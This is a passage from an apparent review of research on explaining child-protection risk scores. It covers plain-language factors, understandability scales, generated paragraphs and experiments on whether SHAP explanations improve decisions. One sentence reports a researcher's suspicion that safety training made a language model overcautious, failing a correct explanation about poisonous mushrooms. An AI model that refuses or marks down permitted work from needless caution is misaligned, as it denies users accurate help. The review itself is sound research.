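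People with little data expertise and no real-estate experience clearly preferred the converted factors. Of the 23 people in this group who wrote about what made an explanation in the model's format less useful, 21 reported trouble understanding the factors or their values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Only nine people in the group reported such confusion about the converted factors, and most of them wanted more detail about how a factor was calculated or what it meant in context.

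People with data expertise gave the converted factors lower ratings. Zytek suggests that they missed the precision they were used to. This supports the idea that whether a factor is plain depends on the reader, so developers who test a display on each other may misjudge how plain it is to its intended users.

Screeners are most like the real-estate workers, who know the field but may know little about data. The real-estate workers' ratings rose by only 0.16 points, from 2.72 to 2.88. Many did object to the model's format, and one wrote, "I'm not a numbers guy and I don't understand what 'normalised' means." But the converted factors caused a new problem, because the dataset describes blocks of houses and people in the trade think about individual houses. One participant could not understand why a house would have 190 bedrooms. The instructions had explained that the data described blocks,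 but some participants read the numbers as they would at work. A screener could make a similar mistake in child protection if a model counted referrals for a household and the screener assumed that they all concerned one child.

Zytek then showed 20 new participants the two versions side by side and asked which was more useful. The 12 people with little data expertise chose the converted version in 110 of 120 pairs. The other eight chose it in 61 of 80, even though people with similar expertise had given it lower ratings in the earlier study. People can prefer one version without thinking either is very good. In the earlier study, the people with no relevant expertise rated only about 40 percent of the converted explanations as very or extremely useful.

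These studies show that many people dislike factors in the model's format, but they don't show that people understand the factors once they are converted to plain language. Participants didn't have to say which factor mattered most, predict what would happen if one changed, or make a decision. A reader can see "past referrals: 2," which has all four properties of a plain factor, and still think that referrals lower the score.

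Some participants also gave an explanation a lower rating because they disagreed with the model's reasoning, despite instructions not to. An explanation that reveals a model's poor reasoning may therefore get a lower rating than one that hides it.

### Measuring how well people understand a factor

A rating of a whole explanation does not show which factor made it hard to understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire about individual factors, with eight statements for numerical factors and nine for categorical ones. Raters mark how strongly they agree with each statement, from 1 to 5, and a factor's score is its average rating.

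Most of the statements are about the factor itself, such as "I know what this feature measures." For numbers, one statement covers whether the rater can easily tell if a value is high or low, which a reader of a contribution display needs to know. The last three statements are the same in both versions and are about whether the factor is important for the outcome, whether a model should use it, and whether its influence is fair.

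Rossberg and colleagues refined the statements with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot study of 89 people. They then asked 1,440 people online to each rate three of nine factors from hiring, medicine and lending, such as a personality score, total cholesterol or a credit score. They used half of the responses to select the statements and the other half to check that these fell into two groups, one about the factor and one about its relation to the outcome. In the second half, the correlation between the two groups was 0.44 for numerical factors and 0.68 for categorical ones. Knowing what a factor is and thinking it should count are therefore related but separate, much like "understandable" and "meaningful" in the taxonomy.

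Averaging the two groups of statements into one score hides this distinction. Suppose screeners know exactly what a count of food-aid payments is but strongly object to its use. They might give it 5 on the five statements about the factor and 1 on the three about the outcome, for an average of 3.5. A blood test that they only half understand but consider relevant could get 3 on the first five statements and 4, 4 and 5 on the other three, which also averages 3.5. Despite the equal scores, the county should reconsider using the food-aid count and explain the blood test better. An agency that uses the scale should report the two parts separately.

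The scale is meant to measure understanding, so it is odd to include a statement about whether a factor's influence is fair. The researchers kept that statement but left out a focus group's suggestion to ask whether a factor is a fair measure and might introduce bias, because the suggestion was not about understanding.

The scale also relies on raters' own judgment of what they understand. Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as being able to explain a concept adequately to someone else, but they did not ask anyone to explain a factor. Asking a few raters to do so would show how far to trust the scores.

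### Choosing factors that people understand

Developers can use such scores before they train a model. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg and colleagues collected ratings from 54 people for two public datasets, one on phone customers who leave their provider and one on using medical measurements to predict whether a person smokes. For each dataset, they took the ten most informative factors, kept the five that people understood best, and trained models on those. They compared these models with ones trained on the five most informative factors.

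The average factor became about a third of a point more understandable on the five-point scale. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. The factors rated least understandable were whether a customer has a partner and how well a person hears with the left ear. But both are familiar ideas, so the raters were probably unsure how the dataset recorded them. If so, explaining the units would help more than dropping the factors.

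Choosing familiar factors also did not solve the encoding problem. The generated explanations still gave reasons such as a contract that "is not Month-to-month," because the software had split the type of contract into yes-or-no factors. Rossberg and colleagues suggest merging these factors before writing the explanation, but expect this to make the explanation less faithful to the model. That concern seems mistaken for a linear model. The type of contract determines the value of every one of these factors, so merging them loses detail without misrepresenting the prediction.

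*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure from *Improving Explanations* with about 30 ratings per factor and a slightly different way of shortlisting. It also asked readers what they thought of the results, which *Improving Explanations* did not. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two possible outcomes, hardly changed, going from 75.4 to 75.3 percent for the phone customers and from 75.4 to 75.5 percent for the smokers.

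These figures compare one set of five factors with another, so they do not show how much performance drops when a model uses only five. A similar model with all 24 medical factors averaged 83.1 percent. In that dataset, shortening the list lowered performance by over seven points, but choosing familiar factors did not lower it further. For the phone customers, the model with all 19 factors did no better than the models with five. An agency should therefore use its own data to check how each choice affects performance.

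The study recruited 126 people to judge the explanations and kept the answers of 119. Of these, 59 rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The versions with more understandable factors scored 1.0 points higher for the phone customers and 0.1 higher for the smokers, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The other 60 saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the version with more understandable factors in 185 of 300 choices for the phone customers and 200 of 300 for the smokers.

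As in Zytek's studies, the preference was much clearer when people compared the two versions directly than when they rated each one separately. The versions shared two or three of their five factors, which limited how much the ratings could differ. But a screener will normally see only one version, so the separate ratings are closer to her situation. Rossberg and colleagues also point out that they measured perceived rather than actual understanding.

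The one report of a similar exercise in child protection is in Zewe (2022), *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*. Zytek told Zewe that her team had retrained the child welfare model using only factors that met the team's definitions of interpretability, and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible." The article gives neither a figure for the loss nor the number of factors that remained. The result is plausible because many of the Colorado factors are near-duplicates, so when developers drop one, others can replace it. It may not hold elsewhere, since Zytek warns in her thesis that limiting a model to interpretable factors sometimes reduces performance significantly.

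The near-duplicates also limit what such retraining achieves. If the developers drop the factors about food aid because screeners do not see why they matter, the model can still use dozens of other factors from the public benefits records, many of which also indicate that a family is poor. Poverty might affect the score as much as before, but the display would no longer contain the row that made screeners ask about it.

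### Plain words that mislead

*The Need for Interpretable Features* warns that developers can use plain language to hide what a model does. Its example is a model that predicts whether people will commit another crime and rates Black people as higher risk. A dishonest developer could merge race with other factors under the heading "socioeconomic factors," and a reader would not know that race had affected the prediction.

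The same thing can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a display combines food aid (+0.60) and a long period at the same address (−0.50) into a row called "family circumstances," with a bar of only +0.10. A screener would see a small effect with a reasonable name, although food aid had substantially raised the predicted risk.

One way to judge a conversion is whether a reader who knows the definitions could work out from the row what the model received. This is possible for "past referrals: 2" and for a merged age group, but not for a total that combines types of abuse with different weights, and even less so for "family circumstances." Broad headings may help organize a long list, but the individual bars should remain visible underneath.

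Shorter wording can also change the meaning of a single factor. One row in Sibyl's final display counts past referrals for a parent in which one of the reasons was in the category "emotional." A referral is only an allegation, so shortening this label to "history of emotional abuse" would present accusations as established facts to a team deciding whether to investigate the family. "Past reports of emotional abuse" is almost as short and avoids this mistake.

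Smoother explanations may also make people trust a model more than they should, which Rossberg and colleagues mention in *Improving Explanations* as a known risk of written explanations. None of the studies of converted factors measured trust, but Zytek's results give some reason to doubt that plain factors always increase it. Participants with neither data expertise nor real-estate experience questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on converted explanations, for example by objecting that median income had too much influence on the price. They did so in only one comment on explanations in the model's format.

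Seven comments are not much evidence, but the pattern makes sense because people can object to a factor only if they know what it is. The screener who questioned the missing dates of birth could do so because the row was in ordinary words, and might not have questioned it if the label had been "M_miss_DOB."

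## Bars, lists and written explanations compared

After an agency has calculated how much each factor contributed to a child's risk score and put the factors into plain language, it must choose whether to present them as a chart, a list or a paragraph. Paragraphs used to be expensive, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write one from a table of contributions for less than a cent. People often like these paragraphs, and in some tests the paragraphs help them understand the prediction model, but experiments have not shown that they help people make better decisions.

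### One child in three forms

The invented child from the worked example is an infant with two past referrals and one past placement in foster care. Her contributions look like this as a chart:

| Factor | Lowers the risk | Raises the risk |
|---|---:|:---|
| Past placement in foster care: yes | | ███████████ |
| Age: under 1 | | █████████ |
| Past referrals: 2 | ███ | |

As a ranked list, they become:

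1. Past placement in foster care: raises the risk (+1.08)
2. Age under 1: raises the risk (+0.90)
3. Two past referrals: lowers the risk (−0.30)

A paragraph could read:

> The model estimates a 21 percent chance of removal for this child, compared with 4.7 percent for a child who is average on every factor. Her past placement in foster care raises the estimate most, followed closely by her age. She has two past referrals, fewer than the average of four, and this lowers the estimate slightly.

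The chart makes it obvious that two factors matter about equally and the third matters much less. It does not give exact amounts or explain why two referrals count in the child's favor. The list gives exact amounts, but in log-odds, which few screeners could interpret, and its numbering makes the steps between factors look equal. The paragraph can state the comparison with the average child, which readers most need to make sense of the referrals. But it uses words such as "slightly" instead of amounts, and a paragraph about ten factors would take much longer to read than ten bars.

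Writing an explanation also involves ordering and connecting sentences, which can add meaning that the numbers do not have. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, compare two written versions of the same five contributions to a credit decision. The plain version predicts a good credit risk and gives the amount of credit a contribution of +0.13, without mentioning that positive numbers here count towards a bad risk. Many readers would get the direction wrong. The story-like version gives the correct direction, but it also describes the model as starting with the amount of credit and then changing course as it considers the applicant's age, a sequence that is not present in SHAP contributions.

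Cedro and Martens prefer the story-like version because research on reading suggests that people understand connected accounts more easily than lists of facts. They propose seven automatic measures of how story-like an explanation is. One measures how much less predictable the text becomes when its sentences are shuffled. But contributions mean the same thing in any order, so a text can score well on it only if the writer has added an order. The seven measures evaluate only the text and do not show whether anyone understands it better.

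### How Explingo writes and grades paragraphs

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that turns SHAP contributions into prose. Zytek describes it at greater length in her thesis. One part, the Narrator, sends the language model GPT-4o the largest contributions, each with the factor's name and value, and a line about what the model predicts. For a house with 2,090 square feet of living space and a contribution of 16,382.07, GPT-4o might write that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. SHAP has already calculated the contributions, so the language model only has to put them into words. The researchers chose this approach because a language model that explains a prediction directly is more likely to make things up.

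Developers can also give the Narrator a few sample explanations to imitate. Some readers want exact figures and others want a casual summary, so Zytek left the style to whoever sets up the system.

The other part, the Grader, uses GPT-4o to check each paragraph. It grades accuracy (whether the values and directions are right), completeness (whether every factor appears with its value and direction) and fluency (how closely the style matches the samples). A formula grades conciseness from the word count. Each grade is worth up to 4 points, for a maximum of 16. An agency could use the Grader to decide when a paragraph scores too low and show the ordinary bars instead.

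To test how well the Grader judged accuracy, the researchers wrote 50 paragraphs, some with deliberate errors, and labeled them by hand. The Grader matched 48 of the labels and passed one of the 16 inaccurate paragraphs. It would probably do worse on new paragraphs, because the researchers had revised its instructions to improve its agreement with these same labels. Before the revisions, it often missed errors in the direction of a factor's effect if the numbers were correct. Such an error would be serious in screening because it would present a risk factor as protective.

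The researchers then tested the Narrator on four public datasets about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malware in PDF files and students' results. They wrote samples in two or three styles for each dataset, nine sets in all. They generated 2,197 paragraphs with 13 versions of the prompt, and the table shows the average grades for four of these versions.

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
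|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.2 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

Each paragraph either passes or fails on accuracy, so an average of 3.11 out of 4 means that only 78 percent passed. Without samples, every paragraph passed. The version with the highest total failed about one time in twenty, but its higher style grades offset this. Its failure rate may be higher, because the thesis also reports results by set for the two best versions, and the accuracy grades there average only 3.2.

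The total also overstates how much the hand-written samples help. Fluency and conciseness both measure how closely a paragraph resembles those samples, so a prompt without them was bound to score poorly on both. An agency that explains risk scores to screeners should give accuracy much more weight than style, and might reasonably prefer the wordier paragraphs.

Some of the failures may have been the Grader's mistakes. In one of the two malware sets, no paragraph passed on accuracy, but the samples used relative terms such as "large" and the Grader had no averages to check them against. The Narrator had no averages either, so it had no basis for calling a value large. The people who wrote the samples seem to have had trouble with this too, since they called a 74 KB file "larger" in one sample and a 7 KB file "large" in another. The solution is to include each factor's average in the prompt,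 which Zytek plans to try. The averages are needed to explain any SHAP contribution properly, because each contribution is a comparison with an average.

The Grader also failed a paragraph which said that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odor made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek says the paragraph was correct, and suspects that safety training made the language model overcautious about mushrooms. But in one of the hand-written samples, the same two features make a mushroom less likely to be poisonous, so the failing grade may have had some basis.

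Zytek also tried a much smaller language model that can run on an organization's own computers, which would matter to an agency that cannot send family records to an outside company. The small model's explanations matched the style well but sometimes got the contributions wrong.

### Plain wording and added reasons

Rewording a contribution is different from giving a reason for it. In Zytek's example, a paragraph attributes a house's higher predicted price to its construction in 1930. A language model could add that older houses in this market are worth more because of their better materials and unique history. Zytek suggests that such additions could help people learn from unexpected patterns. But the contributions contain nothing about building materials, so the added reason would come from what the language model had learned elsewhere. It might be true, but a reader would naturally assume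 that the prediction was based on it.

The Grader might not flag such an addition, because it checks only values and directions. People add reasons too, as in one hand-written sample that says a student is less likely to pass partly because "we have seen that male students tend to be more likely to fail." The SHAP contribution shows only that being male lowered this student's predicted chance of passing. With the two best versions of the prompt, every paragraph written in the style of the set containing this sample passed the accuracy check.

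In child protection, "her past placement raises her predicted risk" is plain wording. Adding "because her parents have struggled to keep her safe" gives a reason that accuses her parents of something the model cannot support.

Added reasons do the most damage when the risk model has learned an odd pattern. For example, one screener objected that parents' missing dates of birth could not be protective. A language model could easily have added that parents with missing records tend to have had little contact with the authorities, and the screener might then have accepted a pattern that deserved investigation. An agency that wants to add background from its own experts should keep it visibly separate from the risk model's factor contributions.

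### What people like and what they understand

Many studies of these formats collect only opinions. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) explained a model that predicts lymphedema, a swelling of the arm that can follow breast cancer treatment. The model produces if-then rules. Thirty people, some of them AI experts, rated the raw rules, a radar graph with one spoke per factor, and a list of factors with percentages. They found the graph and the list much easier to interpret and more useful than the rules, with no clear difference between the two. The AI experts' ratings did not differ clearly from the others'.

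The study did not test whether participants understood what they saw. The percentages reflect how often a factor appears in the rules that apply to a patient. Unlike a contribution display, neither the graph nor the list shows whether the factor raises or lowers the risk. In one list, "never smoker" has a weight of 77 percent, but a reader cannot tell whether that means higher or lower risk. Participants still preferred these displays to the rules.

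In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten people new to machine learning and ten experts used a program that displays SHAP contributions, global importance, and a curve of how predictions change with one factor. All 20 produced and analyzed the global importance chart, but only 16 did so with the SHAP chart. The novices rated the explanations somewhat higher than the experts did, although the difference could be due to chance. The experts were more critical of missing detail, which novices may not have noticed. No group worked without the explanations, so the study cannot show that they improved confidence, although Abarca and colleagues conclude that they did.

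Medical staff have given similar feedback. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP's colored bars because they gave a quick overview. But several did not at first understand the axis labels or units, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Some wanted the chart to include normal ranges. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that combined SHAP with generated text, and 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust. They did not see the chart without the text, so it is unclear which of the two they trusted. Their answers also do not show whether their trust was justified.

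A fair comparison of formats has to show the same contributions in each. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) did this with cancer risk estimates, which they explained to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They used a simple alternative to SHAP that resets one factor to a healthy value and shows how much the risk changes. Half of each group saw the results as bars and the other half as a list of short sentences. Everyone also saw a SHAP chart for other patients.

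Members of the public rated their understanding of the sentences at 6.55 out of 10 and of the bars at 5.49. Medical students rated the two about equally, at 6.73 for sentences and 6.81 for bars. Trust did not differ clearly between sentences and bars in either group. Sentences may therefore help people who are less used to charts, but screeners could resemble either group.

Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Estimated success rates ranged from 24 to 39 percent, and only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and then only with the simpler method. Although most participants did not understand the percentages, most could identify the factor that mattered most. Among the public, 72 percent did so in at least three of their four cases, as did 86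 percent of the medical students. The analysis combined bars and sentences, so it does not show which format people understood better.

One of the wrong descriptions was that each percentage is a share of the predicted risk. For an example patient with a predicted risk of 31.9 percent, the six displayed percentages add up to about 108. The percentages overlap because the method removes each factor while leaving all the others in place, so the same part of the risk can be counted under several factors. SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value, which is an advantage in either format.

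*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Martens and colleagues on stories generated from SHAP contributions. General users found the stories more convincing than the contributions alone in 93 percent of cases. They also did much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning with the stories. But the stories did not change how often users' own decisions agreed with the AI's.

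### Following advice more often

Marusich and colleagues measured decisions directly in an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw a table of facts and an AI prediction, and three quarters also saw a generated explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

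People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Explanations designed to persuade did not improve accuracy either, and the most persuasive ones slowed people down. The language model made both the predictions and the explanations, so the explanations did not describe each factor's calculated contribution. Paragraphs based on SHAP might have a different effect.

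Following advice more often is not in itself an improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, close to its accuracy in this experiment, and that an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice in every case. They then make 3.5 more correct decisions where the AI is right and 1.5 fewer where it is wrong. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, although people are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the explanation has this effect only where the AI is wrong, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Accuracy stays the same if the increase in following advice is two and a third times as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

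A change that produces more correct screening decisions overall could still do more harm than good, because two fewer unnecessary investigations may not make up for wrongly screening out one more child.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested paragraphs generated from SHAP, with language models standing in for human readers. The paragraphs explained predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. They made no detectable difference to the readers' accuracy on four tasks, such as estimating how far off a prediction was. In one of these tasks, a paragraph about a different week raised the readers' confidence almost as much as the paragraph about the correct week did.

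For a fifth task, the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with figures that were implausible for the season, which made the predictions unreliable. The readers identified 30 percent of these predictions as unreliable without a paragraph and 15 percent with one. When the data were normal, they correctly accepted 95 percent of predictions without a paragraph and 98 percent with one. The paragraphs seem to have made the readers more likely to accept predictions in general. The language model that wrote the paragraphs described the implausible figures as if they made sense.

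The readers were the same two language models that had written the paragraphs, so this is weak evidence about people. But the same danger could arise in child protection, where a fluent paragraph might explain a low score that was based on missing records. Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking for unusual data separately and displaying any warning before the paragraph.

People's opinions are unlikely to reveal whether an explanation has this kind of effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors who rated the explanations more useful were not measurably more likely to follow the AI's suggestions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians reported less trust in some of the AI's advice than in a standard clinical score, yet were more likely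 to agree with the AI.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked while they considered AI recommendations, some of which were unsafe. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But when a recommendation was unsafe, they did not look noticeably longer at any of the four types of explanation, which might have helped them find out what was wrong.

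## Experiments that measure decisions

Researchers test whether contributions improve decisions by comparing people who see them with people who do not, on cases whose outcomes the researchers already know. In most of these experiments, people who saw a prediction with its contributions decided no better than people who saw the prediction alone. Most participants were lay people. The results from fraud analysts and employment counselors, who used contributions in their own line of work, are more relevant to screeners.

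### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has people decide alone, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus its contributions. The contributions are shown to help only if people decide better with them than with the prediction alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticize an earlier study for not testing the prediction on its own. In that study, five anesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with explained predictions than without any help, but the whole improvement could have come from the predictions.

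Researchers also need to count decisions separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 predictions right. The table shows invented numbers of correct decisions.

| | Alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right (70 cases) | 45 | 49 | 56 |
| Prediction wrong (30 cases) | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| All cases | 64 | 67 | 67 |

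When people see the contributions, they follow 19 of the 30 wrong predictions instead of 12. They also follow seven more of the right ones, so the number of correct decisions stays at 67, and a study that reported only average accuracy would show no effect.

### Lay participants

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments, four studies about apartment prices with 3,800 people in total. Everyone saw the same New York apartments and the same predicted prices, which came from a linear model. The model used two factors for some participants and eight for others, and only some participants could see the coefficients. Showing coefficients is similar to a contribution display, but coefficients do not compare an apartment with the average one.

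The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw a two-factor model with its coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-factor model without coefficients. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one but worse estimates than the model, so following it more closely would have helped them.

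The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

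The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw coefficients were then better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, participants saw a note on the screen that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing coefficients essentially disappeared. The coefficients had probably given people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout. These results support the practice of Colorado's screening teams, who discuss the allegation before anyone looks up the score.

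The third experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*<sub>2</sub> is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Participants gave about the same weight to the two-factor model with visible coefficients as to the eight-factor model without them.

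In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested SHAP bars directly. Participants used eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and then made a final choice. The model was right in 75 percent of these cases, and participants on their own were right in about 65 percent.

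Some participants saw how often the model was right about similar people, such as eight times out of ten. They switched to the model's answer more often when this number was high. Participants who saw SHAP bars switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low. Neither the number nor the bars clearly improved accuracy.

Only nine people saw the bars, and the comparison groups were the same size, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But a larger sample would not have made it easier for participants to judge the model's confidence from the bars. A prediction is uncertain when the bars in the two directions nearly cancel, and few people without training would think to add them up. They would be more likely to check whether the longest bar made sense, and it often did. Being married, for example, was a sensible reason to predict a high income whether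 or not the model was confident.

People had similar trouble with predictions about defendants and borrowers. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) paid participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and whether loan applicants would default. Explanations did not help participants judge how good the model's advice was.

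*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of explanation, including scores for each factor's importance, with no explanation. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual assistant. None of the explanations changed how often people followed the suggestions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so errors in a method such as SHAP cannot account for this result.

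Some early studies did find that explanations improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reexamined one by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception. The model was right 87 percent of the time, and people on their own were right 51 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong, which raised accuracy because the model was so much better than they were. An agency should therefore be wary of a reported gain in accuracy until it knows how much better the model was than its own workers.

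### Fraud analysts

Lay participants might ignore contributions that an expert could use. Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who review purchases for a large online retailer. A model gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system generally approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617, and the analysts review the uncertain ones in between.

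In the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts reviewed 1,300 past purchases, half of them fraudulent. For some purchases, they saw only the details, and for others they also saw the fraud score. For a third set, they saw the score and six factors, with each factor's contribution shown in red or green. SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees) calculated the contributions.

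Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes. They used 500 purchases per condition and kept the share of fraud at its real level of 15 percent. Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In two new conditions, the analysts saw factors that the researchers had chosen at random, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

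| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
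| With random factors | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant factors | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The last column is a measure that Amarasinghe and colleagues introduced because accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. With their estimates of what each mistake costs the retailer, it is

$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,F}{4\,L}$$

*B* is the total value of the legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, *F* the value of the fraudulent ones they approved, and *L* the value of all legitimate purchases. The 4 is the purchase itself (1) plus the customer's future purchases, which the researchers valued at three times as much (3). Blocking an honest customer's $100 purchase costs $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300.

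Analysts who saw LIME were right most often but lost the most revenue, although the difference could be due to chance. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have caught no fraud. The same problem arises in child protection, where most children do not go into foster care, so a team could be accurate on average and still miss most of the children in danger.

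In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts less accurate, and adding contributions appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and adding contributions only slowed them down. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the later experiment's more realistic design.

The share of fraud explains part of it. The analysts approved most purchases, which is sensible when fraud is rare but causes many mistakes when half the purchases are fraudulent. If only 15 percent had been fraudulent, and the analysts had made errors on fraudulent and legitimate purchases at the same rates as in 2021, their accuracy would have been about 77 percent with the details only, 72 percent with the score, and 79 percent with SHAP, so they would no longer have decided best without help.

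But SHAP would still have had a seven-point lead over the score alone, so something else must have removed it. The biggest change was in how well the analysts did with the score alone. They caught 49 percent of the fraud, up from 25 percent in 2021, and wrongly blocked 12 percent of legitimate purchases, down from 20 percent. A realistic mix of cases may have suited their habits better, or they may have improved with practice. The low 2021 figure may also have been partly due to chance, since it came from only 200 purchases. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from contributions as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the three methods and the score alone, so the gain may not have been real.

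In the second experiment, analysts did about as well with random or irrelevant factors as with real contributions. They recognized the bad explanations, since they rated the information much lower and felt less confident. But neither recognizing a bad explanation nor seeing a good one changed the quality of their decisions.

Real contributions did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME, although the rise for SHAP could be due to chance. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), the confidence of about 300 participants rose slightly when they saw a prediction, but no further when they also saw an explanation.

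In 2021, the analysts gave TreeInterpreter the most favorable ratings of the three methods, even though they were least accurate with it. They were less convinced that LIME helped them decide faster. LIME's explanations were repetitive, drawing on only 34 of the model's 111 factors and including the same one in about 90 percent of cases. Allegheny County screeners asked to see only the unusual factors for a similar reason.

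Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the irrelevant and random factors last. Some of the extra time they took with SHAP may have gone to getting used to a new display. The second experiment also had only about 75 fraudulent purchases per condition. Analysts caught 49 percent of them with the score alone and 38 to 41 percent with contributions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that contributions made analysts catch less fraud.

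### Employment counselors

Employment counselors' work is closer to screening. They meet people in person, look at a risk score, and help decide what support each person gets. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how Portugal's employment agency classifies newly unemployed people as having a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counselors then assign them to retraining or to support with job applications.

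Researchers tested explained predictions in a European agency, apparently the Portuguese one, from October 2019 to June 2020. Counselors at six job centers saw a probability and a risk level from an XGBoost model and could change the level. The 79 counselors at three randomly chosen centers also saw six factors selected by SHAP, with their contributions, while the 77 at the other centers did not. In December 2021 the researchers checked who had stayed unemployed.

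Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that the explanations slightly raised the counselors' confidence and had a negligible effect, on average, on the quality of their decisions. In one group of cases, however, the display seems to have done harm.

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, looked for factors on which the counselors and the model disagreed and found one, college education. The model tended to predict a higher risk for people with a college education. At centers without the display, counselors tended to lower the predicted risk for these people, presumably because they believed that a degree protects against unemployment.

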